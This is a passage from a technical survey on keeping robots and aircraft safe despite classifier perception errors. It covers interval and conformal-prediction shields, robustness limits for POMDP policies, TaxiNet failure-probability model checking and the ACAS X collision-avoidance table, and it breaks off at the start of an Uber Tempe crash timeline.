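$$\Pr(X\ge k\mid p^-)=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad \Pr(X\le k\mid p^+)=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

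Here $X$ is the count in $n$ independent images, and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. When $k=0$, the lower end is 0 and the upper end solves $(1-p^+)^n=\alpha/2$. For the zero count in TaxiNet, the upper end at 95% confidence is 0.18%, so a label of 2 no longer rules out class 1.

The guarantee holds only if every interval contains the true rate. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so 95% confidence in all nine entries of the TaxiNet table requires about 99.4% confidence in each. This raises the upper end of the interval for the zero entry to 0.28%. Scarbro and Mangal chose Clopper–Pearson intervals over the narrower Wilson intervals because Wilson intervals can miss the true rate too often, especially when it is near 0 or 1.

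The shield must then track every belief that some choice of rates within the intervals could have produced. Updating these beliefs after a state transition is easy because the transition probabilities are known and the update is linear. Updating them after a reading is harder because Bayes' rule multiplies each state's probability by an uncertain rate and divides by the total, which can make a convex set of beliefs non-convex. The number of extreme cases also grows rapidly. With 16 states, there are $2^{16}=65{,}536$ ways to set each rate to one end of its interval, and each corner of the old set could combine with any of them at every step.

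Scarbro and Mangal therefore compute a simpler set, called an envelope, that is guaranteed to contain all these beliefs. It records only the lowest and highest possible probability of each state. A linear programme, an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, finds each of these bounds after two changes to the problem:

1. The product $u=yw$ of a state's probability $y$ and an uncertain rate $w$ is not linear. If $y$ is at least $L$ and $w$ is at least $w^-$, then $(y-L)(w-w^-)\ge 0$, which gives the linear condition $u\ge w^-y+Lw-Lw^-$. Three similar conditions come from the other ends of the two ranges. Together they allow every true product and some false ones.
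2. The division by the total is not linear either. The programme multiplies all its variables by a common factor that makes the total equal to one, which removes the division without changing the answer.

For each action, another linear programme finds the lowest probability that any belief in the envelope assigns to states where the visible-state shield would allow the action. The interval shield allows the action if this probability is at least a threshold $\beta$. The envelope contains every belief in the exact set and possibly others, so using it can only lower this probability. The interval shield may therefore block a safe action, but it never allows one that it would block if it used the exact set.

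Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states that never change. The probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot receives a reading that has probability 0.65 to 0.95 in state 1 and 0.10 to 0.50 in state 2. The only other reading has probability 0.10 to 0.30 in state 1 and 0.60 to 0.80 in state 2. Each state's two probabilities must add up to one, which narrows the first ranges to 0.7–0.9 and 0.2–0.4. The lowest and highest beliefs in state 1 are then

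$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}=\frac{7}{13}\approx0.538,\qquad \frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2}=\frac{27}{31}\approx0.871$$

If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it at thresholds up to 7/13 (about 0.54) and blocks it at 0.6. A filter that used the midpoint of every range would assign state 1 a probability of 0.73 and allow the action at 0.6.

### A guarantee with two probabilities

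Suppose the robot starts in a set of safe states, and an action that the visible-state shield allows keeps it there with probability at least $\gamma$. Each admitted action is one of these with probability at least $\beta$, so each step is safe with probability at least $\beta\gamma$. Scarbro and Mangal's theorem for $H$ steps is

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps})\ge(\beta\gamma)^H\Big]\ge 1-\alpha$$

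The outer probability is over the sample of labelled images, since an unlucky sample can leave a true rate outside its interval. The inner probability is over the events of a run. With $\alpha=0.05$, at least 95% of possible samples produce a shield that meets the inner bound, but we can't tell from a sample alone whether it is one of them.

The inner bound weakens quickly as runs get longer. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.95$, it guarantees safety for only 36% of 20-step runs. A 99% guarantee would need a threshold of about 0.9995, and a noisy classifier rarely supports such a high belief. The theorem does not cover how often the shield blocks every action.

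### Five shields on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared their envelope shield with four others. The observation shield uses only the latest reading. The single-belief shield runs an ordinary Bayes filter with the estimated rates. The sampling shield tracks 500 beliefs computed from rates chosen at random within the intervals, so it can miss the worst belief and has no guarantee. The fourth is the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues.

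The four tasks were TaxiNet, Obstacle, CartPole and Refuel. TaxiNet has 16 states and uses error rates from real taxiing images. Obstacle has 50 states but only three possible readings. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has 82 states and 82 readings. Refuel, in which a robot must avoid obstacles without running out of fuel, has 344 states and 29 readings. Refuel was modified to hide the fuel warning and the crash signal, because a trained controller solved the original almost perfectly.

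The same kind of trained neural network proposed the actions in every test. If a shield blocked a proposed action, the robot took a random action that the shield allowed. If the shield allowed none, the run counted as stuck. For each shield, the table gives the percentages of 200 runs that failed and that got stuck, at the threshold with the fewest failures. The true rates varied randomly between runs, within the intervals.

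| Shield | TaxiNet: fail / stuck | Obstacle: fail / stuck | CartPole: fail / stuck | Refuel: fail / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Not feasible |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Not feasible | Not feasible |

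On CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters. On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the observation-based and support-based shields have few failures only because they stop nearly every run. TaxiNet has no winning support, so Carr and colleagues' guarantee does not apply there. The shields that use both history and probabilities let many more runs finish.

The envelope shield's advantage over the single belief is fairly clear on Obstacle but doubtful on TaxiNet. Each figure comes from the best of nine thresholds, chosen using the same runs that measured it, so the optimiser's curse described earlier applies. At the strictest threshold, 0.95, the envelope shield failed in 34% of TaxiNet runs, barely less than the single belief's 35.5%. In a separate test with unfavourable rates, the lowest failure rate was 27% for the envelope shield and 29.5% for the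 single belief, but the envelope shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs, compared with 0.5% for the single belief.

Scarbro and Mangal found the unfavourable rates by searching within the intervals for a fixed set that made the robot fail often. In their main comparison using these rates, the TaxiNet gap was wider, at 27% against 37.5%. But they tested each candidate set on only five runs and targeted the envelope shield where possible, so they may not have found the worst rates for the other shields. On Obstacle, the single belief failed less often with the "adversarial" rates (12%) than with random ones (16%).

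Choosing thresholds to maximize completed runs changes the ranking. The single belief then completes 63% of TaxiNet runs and the envelope shield 53%. On Refuel, the observation shield completes 97% and fails in 3%, while the single belief completes 62%. None of the five methods is an unshielded controller, so the comparison does not show how much of that 97% is due to the shield.

The envelope is also slow to compute. On TaxiNet, one decision took 9.4 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampling and 83 milliseconds with the envelope. The envelope is therefore fast enough there for ten decisions a second, but it was already impractical on CartPole, which has 82 states. On Refuel, sampling took 384 milliseconds, and the support-based shield failed because the hidden fuel level and crash signal produced too many possible supports to list.

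### Shields built on conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, a classifier reports a set of labels instead of one. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in control. The designer runs the classifier on labelled calibration images and gives each image a score, which is higher when the classifier assigned less probability to the true label. For 95% coverage with 99 images, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. For a new image, the predicted set contains every label that would score no higher than the cutoff if it were the true one. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time.

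Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues built a shield that allows an action only if a shield built for visible states would allow it in every state in the conformal prediction set. The method doesn't require a model of how states produce images. They tested it in a small simulation of a robot following a taxiway, with 15 states and 5,500 images. The conformal shield generally led to fewer failures than a shield that used only the network's single best label. Raising the coverage reduced failures further, but it also made the sets larger, and the robot got stuck more often.

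The shield has no memory, so it can't combine weak readings. In the corridor, a detector that gives only a label and is right 90% of the time cannot reach 95% coverage by predicting a single state. Its predicted set therefore always contains both states, so the shield never lets the robot enter, however many readings agree.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches using the perception data from that study. At its lowest failure rate, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. With 95% coverage, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The single belief had the highest completion rate, 38%.

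That comparison assumed that coverage held during the runs, but coverage can fall when the policy changes, because it is an average over the states in the calibration data. Suppose the predicted set is right 99% of the time near the centre line, where 90% of the images come from, and 59% of the time near the edge, for an average of 95%. If the robot spends half its time near the edge under a new policy, coverage falls to 79%, even with the same camera and network. Per-state intervals hold however often the robot visits each state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration data come from an agent that acts at random without a shield, and they leave the intended safety guarantee unproven.

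*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance between the old and new data. In the taxiway example that distance is 0.4, so the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 40 percentage points, but it falls by 16. Reweighting the calibration data can correct for a known shift, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the required density ratios are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data such as images.

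Setting a safety distance from data becomes circular when people react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that keeps a safety distance from a pedestrian's predicted path. Updating the distance with new data changes how the car drives, and the pedestrian then behaves differently from the data. The paper's remedy is to widen the distance by an upper bound on the pedestrian's reaction. If 95% of pedestrians stay within 0.8 metres of the prediction and the new plan can shift a pedestrian by at most 0.2 metres, the car allows for 1 metre. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar correction. Both methods require the designer to know how strongly the environment can react, which is hard to establish for pedestrians.

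Adaptive methods need no such bound, but their guarantees are weaker. Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, adjust the coverage level after each prediction, depending on whether it was right. They combine the resulting regions around pedestrians with a support-based shield inside POMCP. Their safety target is an average over time, so a robot could meet a 95% target even if all its violations happened at crowded crossings. They also assume that the robot sees every pedestrian's current position exactly, which leaves out classifier errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that another approach, repeated recalibration, has been proved to converge under certain conditions, but not to maintain coverage after each update.

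### Wrong dynamics, drifting rates and repeated errors

Every shield here relies on a model of how actions change the state. In the four benchmarks, $\gamma$ is 1, so an action allowed by the visible-state shield never takes the system out of the safe set. If ice or wind made a real vehicle leave the safe set once in 1,000 steps and the designer knew this rate, the bound for 20 steps would shrink by only about 2%. If the designer didn't know the rate, the envelope would also contain the wrong beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee applies to the finite model, so a continuous system needs a separate bound on the error from merging its states.

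The intervals account for the uncertainty from small samples, but a dirty lens or a new airport can still push a true error rate outside them. They also describe the average error rate in each state, so a robot that stays in the worst part of a merged state can face a rate outside the interval, no matter how many images the designer collects.

The envelope also requires readings to be independent given the state. Suppose the corridor detector's accuracy is known to lie between 85% and 94%, and the shield's threshold is 0.95. After two "clear" readings, the lowest belief that the corridor is clear is 97%, so the shield lets the robot in. If the detector is 90% accurate but repeats its first reading, 10% of those entries hit an obstacle, twice the rate the threshold allows. Raising the threshold to 0.99 only adds a third reading, and the collision rate stays at 10%. The benchmarks could not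 reveal this weakness because the simulator drew each reading independently.

Carr and colleagues' shield would keep the robot out of this corridor, because repeating an impossible reading does not make it possible. But the shield would also keep the robot out of every clear corridor.

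## Checking a finished policy against measured perception errors

A shield changes a policy's actions at run time. A designer can also analyse a finished policy before deployment without changing it. One kind of analysis finds how far a sensor's error rates can change before the policy loses too much value. Another uses measured error rates to calculate how often the whole system would fail.

### How wrong the sensor model may be

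A robust planner starts from a range of error rates and looks for a policy. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, the designer starts from a policy and looks for the range. The paper calls this the Policy Observation Robustness Problem. The designer supplies a finite-state controller $\pi$, an assumed observation model $O$ and the largest acceptable loss of value $\Delta$. The answer is the largest deviation $\delta$ for which

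$$V^{\pi}(O)-V^{\pi}(O')\le\Delta\quad\text{whenever}\quad |O'(z\mid s)-O(z\mid s)|\le\delta\ \text{ for all } z \text{ and } s$$

The deviation can affect every state at once. The designer doesn't need to estimate the actual error, which suits hand-written rules and policies derived from an approximate sensor model, such as the policy of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

Raising $\delta$ adds models to the set and removes none, so the worst value can only fall or stay the same. Bisection can therefore find the limit. It tests 0.5 first, then 0.25 if the worst loss at 0.5 is too large and 0.75 otherwise. Each test halves the remaining interval, so 24 tests find the limit to within one ten-millionth.

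Lower accuracy hurts the plan whether the corridor is clear or blocked, so the worst model lowers both rates by the full $\delta$. The plan that enters at a lead of two breaks even at an accuracy of about 81%, so a designer who only wants to avoid a negative value can tolerate a $\delta$ of up to 0.089. A designer who accepts a loss of at most 5% can tolerate a $\delta$ of only 0.006, or an accuracy of 89.4%.

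The paper reports the following limits for near-optimal policies in three standard test problems.

| Task | 5% loss | 25% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
| Baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |
| RockSample(5,5) | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | Never reached |

The Tiger problem closely resembles the corridor. A tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −100, and the game restarts after each opening. Listening gives −1 and is right 85% of the time. The best plan opens a door once the readings that favor it outnumber those that favor the other by two. Each opening then earns 6.68 on average, and the listening before it subtracts 2.68, for a net reward of 4.0. The policy is fragile because its value is a small difference between large gains and large losses. If the accuracy falls by 0.31 percentage points,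 the share of wrong doors rises only from 3.0% to 3.2%, but each wrong door earns 110 less than a right one, so the net reward falls by more than 4%, or by 5% with discounting.

Mistakes have milder consequences in Baby, where a parent hears whether a baby is crying and decides whether to feed it. An unnecessary feed wastes a little effort, and a missed one leaves the baby hungry until the next decision. In RockSample, a rover scans rocks from a distance, collects samples from the good ones and drives to an exit. Even the worst possible sensor reduces that policy's value by only 35%, probably because some of the reward, such as that for reaching the exit, does not depend on the scans.

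A percentage limit also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Adding one point to the reward for every step of Tiger would not change how policies compare with one another. But at the usual discount factor of 0.95, it would raise the total value from 19.4 to 39.4 and double the 5% limit to about 0.006. Similarly, in the paper's cancer-screening example, most of the 98.5 quality-adjusted life years that the policy earns in the model come from years in which the patient is healthy and waits. A completely unreliable test would reduce the total by about 48. A designer can avoid this problem by stating the acceptable loss in absolute terms.

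To use the limit, the designer compares it with test data. Estimating the corridor detector's accuracy to within 0.089 with 95% confidence takes about 45 labelled readings for each state. Estimating it to within 0.006 takes about 10,000, and the 5% limit in Tiger would require about 50,000.

### Error rates that depend on the history

The paper solves the problem for both a fixed and a changing worst case. In a small example that shows how the two can differ, a rover can take a short route through sand or a longer detour. It can cross the sand only if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. Its controller measures grain size and then texture, each with 99% accuracy, and sends the rover into the sand if the readings describe passable sand.

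If the rover misreads both the size and the texture of the sand, the two errors cancel, so it still concludes that it cannot cross large, angular sand that looks small and smooth. It gets stuck only if exactly one reading is wrong. With a deviation of 0.1, the error rate for each reading can rise to 11%. If both rates are fixed at this worst case, the rover enters impassable sand with probability $2\times0.11\times0.89=19.6\%$. An adversary that can change the rates will lower the texture error to 1% after a wrong size reading, so that a second error rarely cancels the first. This raises the probability to $0.89\times0.11+0.11\times0.99=20.7\%$. For a 10% loss of value, the limit on the deviation is 0.1078 if the rates are fixed and 0.1006 if they can change.

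The changing case is easier to compute. The paper proves that an adversary gains nothing from knowing more of the history than the controller's current memory state. A program can therefore build a Markov chain over pairs of hidden state and memory state, give each reading an interval of probabilities, and find the worst value in polynomial time. The chain keeps movements and readings as separate steps, because combining them would let the program choose probabilities that no real sensor model could produce. In the fixed case, the same unknown probability appears in several parts of the chain and must have the same value in each, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

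The difference in running time is large in practice. For a 10% loss in RockSample with 801 states, the program for the changing case took 1.7 seconds and the program for the fixed case took two minutes. With 6,273 states, they took six minutes and three and a half hours. The changing-case program also handled a problem with 16,385 states, whose Markov chain had 1.5 million states, in 31 minutes. The number of sensor probabilities that affect the value matters more than the number of states. RockSample had only two such probabilities, but a 14-state version of Tiger had ten, and the fixed-case program ran out of memory on it.

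A designer can safely use the limit for the changing case whether the model is fixed or changing, and this has little or no downside in the three standard problems. In tests of random fixed models at the edges of the permitted range, the worst ones lost as much as the changing worst case.

The analysis can also help a designer choose between policies. In a factory example, one inspection policy uses a machine with 99% accuracy and another uses a machine with 90% accuracy, and both accept about one in 100 bad parts. The second policy tolerates much larger measurement errors. A single reading from its machine would let through nearly 10% of bad parts, so the policy must combine several readings. Its advantage depends on those readings not repeating the same error.

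The limits for the changing case cover some dependence between readings, but only if the error rate stays within $\delta$ after every history. A corridor detector that repeats its first reading would require a $\delta$ of 0.9. The definition also requires impossible readings to remain impossible, since a controller may have no instruction for a reading its designer never expected. It would therefore not cover replacing the zero in the TaxiNet table with a small error rate.

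### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

To find out how often a system will fail, a designer has to combine the classifier's measured errors with the controller and the vehicle's movement, because a tolerance does not give a failure rate. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this in 2023 for TaxiNet, the Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway.

Two confusion matrices computed from the same 11,108 images replaced the camera and the network. One is the heading table in the first section. The other divides distance from the centre line into five classes: centre (within 1.6 metres), left and right (1.6 to 4.8 metres), and far left and far right (4.8 to 8 metres). The network classifies 84% of the centre images correctly, but only 25% of the far-left images and 36% of the far-right ones, so it is least reliable where the aircraft is closest to the edge. It labels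 38% of the far-left images "centre", but confuses left with right in only 8 of 7,024 images.

The controller acts only on the latest pair of labels. At each step of the resulting Markov chain, the model draws a position label and a heading label from the rows for the true state. The controller looks up whether to go straight, turn left or turn right, and a simple rule moves the aircraft. A turn shifts the aircraft one class sideways and changes its heading. The run fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centre line or its heading is off by more than 35 degrees.

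Even an aircraft that is on the centre line and heading straight often turns. The network labels both its position and heading correctly with probability $0.842\times0.675=57\%$. Some wrong pairs of labels also lead to "straight", so the aircraft goes straight 61% of the time. It turns right 27% of the time and left 12% of the time. If it is already heading right and turns right again, its heading exceeds the limit. The network labels a right heading correctly only 52% of the time, compared with 96% for a left heading, so about nine in ten of the heading failures are to the right.

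A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates the probability that such a chain reaches a given state. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one called PRISM, which took less than a tenth of a second for a typical query. They also added a run-time monitor that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. To build it, they used a separate set of 5,554 images and found patterns of activity inside the network that occurred only with large errors. One pattern appeared in 755 images, and the network's estimate was wrong for all of them.

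The monitor rejects 18% of the 11,108 images. On the rest, heading accuracy rises from 70% to 76% and position accuracy from 62% to 66%. After a rejection the aircraft takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. Running the published chains from the centre line gives these failure probabilities:

| Failure | 3 moves | 3 moves, monitor | 29 moves | 29 moves, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
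| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% | 21% | 14% |
| Heading off by more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% | 25% | 13% |

The monitor therefore cuts the total risk over 29 moves from about 46% to 27%, although it raises accuracy by only a few points. Small gains matter because the controller acts on every label, and any mistake can put the aircraft in a worse position.

The benefit depends on what happens after a rejection. In the model, each new picture has an independent 82% chance of passing, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about three in 100 million. But a second picture from the same spot will look much like the first. If the monitor rejected the second picture too, for the same reason, the aircraft would abort far more often than the model predicts.

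### What the calculation proves

Model checking proves that if the labels and movements in the chain have the assumed probabilities, then failure has the calculated probability. The result applies to a real aircraft only if further assumptions hold.

The check assumes that the measured error rates are correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images for each state are independent samples from the conditions the system will meet in use, and that those conditions do not change. To allow for sampling error, they used a tool called FACT to turn the image counts into a confidence interval for the failure probability. FACT could handle only three moves within a two-hour limit. They also had to leave out every label that had not occurred in the data, which treats those errors as impossible. In one smaller test that FACT could run with and without these labels, including them changed the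 interval little but increased the computing time from 6 seconds to 141.

The chain also draws a new label at each step, independently of earlier mistakes. Suppose an aircraft stays on the far left for five steps. With independent labels, the chance that the network labels its position "centre" all five times is $0.382^5$, or 0.8%. If the first mistake persists because the view hardly changes, the chance is 38%.

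Finally, the states are coarse. Each position class is 3.2 metres wide, and the chain treats every aircraft in a class alike. The braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues showed that such averages can give misleading safety estimates, so the TaxiNet percentages are more useful for comparing designs, such as the system with and without a monitor, than for predicting accidents.

### Separate tables for bright and dark images

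Lighting affects many images in a row, so it is an important source of repeated errors that a single confusion matrix does not show. In 2025, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. The network's heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones. The overall accuracy of 70% implies that about 43% of the images were bright.

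When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network gave both correct labels for 499 dark images but reported a left heading for 621. The controller responds to a reported left heading by turning right, so in the dark its most common response to a correctly aligned aircraft is to steer it off course.

The paper defines a scenario as one environmental condition that lasts for a set number of steps. For each starting state $s$, a program calculates the probability $b(s)$ of failing during the scenario and the probability $A(s,s')$ of surviving and ending in state $s'$. The probability of failing in either of two successive scenarios is then

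$$b(s)=b_1(s)+\sum_{s'}A_1(s,s')\,b_2(s')$$

Suppose a run that starts in state 1 has a 20% chance of failing, a 60% chance of ending in state 1 and a 20% chance of ending in state 2. If a run that starts in state 2 has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of a failure within two consecutive runs, starting in state 1, is $0.2+0.6\times0.2+0.2\times0.1=34\%$.

The table gives results for two TaxiNet scenarios of 20 steps each. Each figure is the worst case over starting distributions that put the aircraft in the stated position with at least 90% probability. "Pooled" uses one table for all images, as if the light changed at random at every step.

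| Light | Starts on the centre line, heading straight | Starts far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The pooled failure rate of 30.7% is a reasonable average. If 43% of runs from the centre line were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, 33% would fail. But an operator who relied on the pooled rate would greatly overestimate the risk in bright light and underestimate it in the dark. The order of bright and dark periods also matters, because an aircraft that has spent 20 steps in the dark is often badly placed when the light improves.

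These numbers also depend on how the designer builds the table. Over 40 moves from the centre line, the 2023 model fails in nearly 60% of runs, about twice the pooled figure, although both models use the same images. One known difference is that the 2023 model draws the position and heading labels independently, while the 2025 model counts them in pairs, which preserves any correlation between errors in the same image. Other modelling choices may contribute to the gap.

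Once a program has calculated $A$ and $b$ for each scenario, it can combine them in any order with little extra work. For TaxiNet, calculating $A$ and $b$ took 80 seconds, while direct calculation with PRISM took 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

The paper also bounds the failure probability when the order of scenarios is unknown in advance. The designer looks for a condition on the starting distribution under which each scenario fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ and the distribution of surviving runs meets the condition again. Any sequence of $k$ scenarios then fails with probability at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. For bright scenarios alone, $\epsilon$ can be 1%, so ten in a row fail with probability at most 9.6%. For an arbitrary mix of bright and dark scenarios, the paper uses an $\epsilon$ of 30.6%, which gives a bound of 84% after five scenarios.

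The second case study, a simulated racing car with a laser scanner, treats each type of track segment as a scenario. From a good starting position, the car failed in at most 6.9% of runs through four right turns but up to 33.8% through four left turns. It never failed on straights. A designer can see from this that left turns need more work, even though the paper advises taking the percentages themselves "with a grain of salt" because the models are so abstract.

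Separate tables remove the dependence that comes from lighting, much as adding "detector fooled here" to the state does in the corridor. Dependence from other causes remains, such as a tyre mark that causes network errors under any light. The paper also assumes that conditions change abruptly between known types and that the type of the racing car's current segment is always known.

### Testing whether the model fits a new environment

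An aircraft may also arrive at an airport that matches none of the designer's tables. Peper and colleagues combine a safety calculation with a test of whether its assumptions hold in a new environment. Their main example is a simulated car that must drive back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top. A network estimates the car's position from images, and a trained policy chooses the throttle.

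They first divide the car's position and speed into 1,073 cells and the network's error into 11 classes. For each cell, they calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each error class, as the interval shield does for its error rates. Merging states also makes the next cell uncertain, so the model lets an adversary choose among all the cells the car might reach. A model checker finds the probability of success under the worst choices. With confidence $1-\alpha$ in the data, the real system should succeed with at least that probability.

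Three gaps in the published procedure could weaken this guarantee. It finds the reachable cells by testing only the corners of each cell, so it could miss an action that the neural policy chooses only in the interior. It also gives intervals only to error classes that occurred in the data. Finally, it divides $\alpha$ among the 11 error classes within a cell but not among the 1,073 cells. If each cell has a 5% chance of containing a wrong interval, about 54 cells could contain one.

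To check whether the old model fits a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect labelled runs there. For each cell, they start with a uniform prior over the possible error rates and update it with the new counts. Their confidence that the old model still fits is the share of the resulting distribution that lies within the old intervals.

Suppose that, for one state in the corridor example, the original tests put the detector's accuracy between 85% and 94%. If the detector is right in 45 of 50 tests in a new building, the posterior probability that its accuracy there lies within the old interval is 71%. With 450 correct readings out of 500, the probability is above 99%, and with 38 out of 50, it is below 4%. A low probability can therefore mean that the environment has changed or that the designer has too little new data.

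Wider intervals make the old model more likely to fit, but they also give the adversary more freedom and lower the guaranteed probability of success. Peper and colleagues present this as a trade-off the designer can adjust. They report that the test reliably distinguished familiar environments from altered ones, both for the car and in an artificial waypoint-following task.

Distinguishing environments is easier than guaranteeing safety in a new one. Peper and colleagues summarise the 1,073 scores by their median, because cells with little data would otherwise make every environment look unfamiliar. But half the cells can score below the median, and they may include the ones where the car is most likely to fail. A guarantee for the whole system requires every cell to fit. Since the method treats the cells as independent, the probability that they all fit is the product of their scores. If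 every cell scored 99%, the product would be about 0.002%.

The test also uses only counts of individual errors, so it can't detect a new environment where the network makes errors at the same rate but in longer consecutive runs.

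## Evidence from aircraft and road vehicles in service

The TaxiNet calculations combined real images with a simulated aircraft. Evidence about complete systems in real traffic comes from an aircraft collision-avoidance programme and from investigations of road accidents.

### A collision-avoidance table computed from a model

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its rules extend each aircraft's path in a straight line and assume that pilots respond after five seconds. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb, and collided with an aircraft whose pilot was obeying TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) states that TCAS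 could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the pilot who was obeying it, but that its rules did not allow this.

Their article describes ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing as a successor. Its designers replaced the rules with a table computed from a Markov decision process. The states are combinations of the aircraft's positions and velocities, divided into as many as 10 million boxes, and the actions are the possible advisories. There is a large penalty for a near collision, a small one for an alert, and further penalties for reversing or strengthening an earlier advisory.

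The program works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each box and each action, it averages the costs of the boxes the aircraft could reach next, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the action. It stores the results and moves one step further back. The calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes.

Assumptions about how quickly pilots respond strongly affect the result. In a simplified version where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, it is best to give no alert with less than five seconds left, because the alert would come too late to help. If pilots might respond at once, a late alert is worthwhile. The full model therefore allows for a wide range of delays.

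Sensor errors enter when the system is running. Every second, a filter combines the new measurements with the motion and sensor models to produce a belief over the aircraft's states, and this belief determines which parts of the table to use. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* describes the policy for ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, as an application of QMDP. This method scores each action by averaging its table values over the belief:

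$$Q(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ if the state is visible from the next step onwards.

In the corridor, QMDP would give looking a value of $10b-1$, as if one look always revealed the truth. Looking would then score higher than entering until the belief in "clear" exceeded 99%, so the robot would wait for a lead of three. If it broke ties between leaving and looking by leaving, it would earn 2.16 instead of the optimal 2.25. ACAS X may overvalue waiting in the same way. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it sometimes delays an alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this avoids unnecessary alerts and advice that the system would later have to reverse. But if the altitude readings are noisy, the system's table overstates how much a short wait will reveal.

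### Testing the table in simulated encounters

The developers tested the logic on four kinds of encounter:

- radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had given an alert
- artificial encounters drawn from a statistical model of US airspace
- simulations of particular procedures, some with deliberate mistakes by pilots or controllers
- unlikely but difficult encounters designed as stress tests

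After each round, experts reviewed the results and chose what to change. The article describes six such rounds.

The main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of 46%, although the article's text gives 47% in one place and 54% in another. ACAS X also gave 56% fewer alerts when aircraft were intentionally flying 500 feet apart in altitude, and 78% fewer when they were 1,000 feet apart. The developers had tuned the logic on the same kinds of encounter, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

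ACAS X did worse than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, giving 2,783 more advisories, an increase of over a third. The developers had left these approaches out of the optimisation model because they carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. ACAS X therefore treats two aircraft on neighbouring approaches like any other pair flying close together. Better sensors alone would not correct this, because they would not show what the pilots intend to do. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest that the other aircraft may have to transmit more information.

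The FAA planned a 2013 flight test that would combine the new logic with existing TCAS sensors, so that any change in performance would come from the logic. The plan included deliberate blunders and parallel approaches. Such a test can show whether the software works on board and whether crews accept its advice, but it cannot measure a collision rate. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet transport aircraft at about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a new system is no worse, airlines would need about 300 million flight hours without a collision.

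Simulation can supply the hours. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's promotional page *ACAS X* mentions billions of virtual flight hours. So many hours reduce statistical error, but they don't reduce any error in the simulator's assumptions about pilots or sensors.

### Changing labels in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Radar produced the first label in the table, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, produced the rest.

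| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
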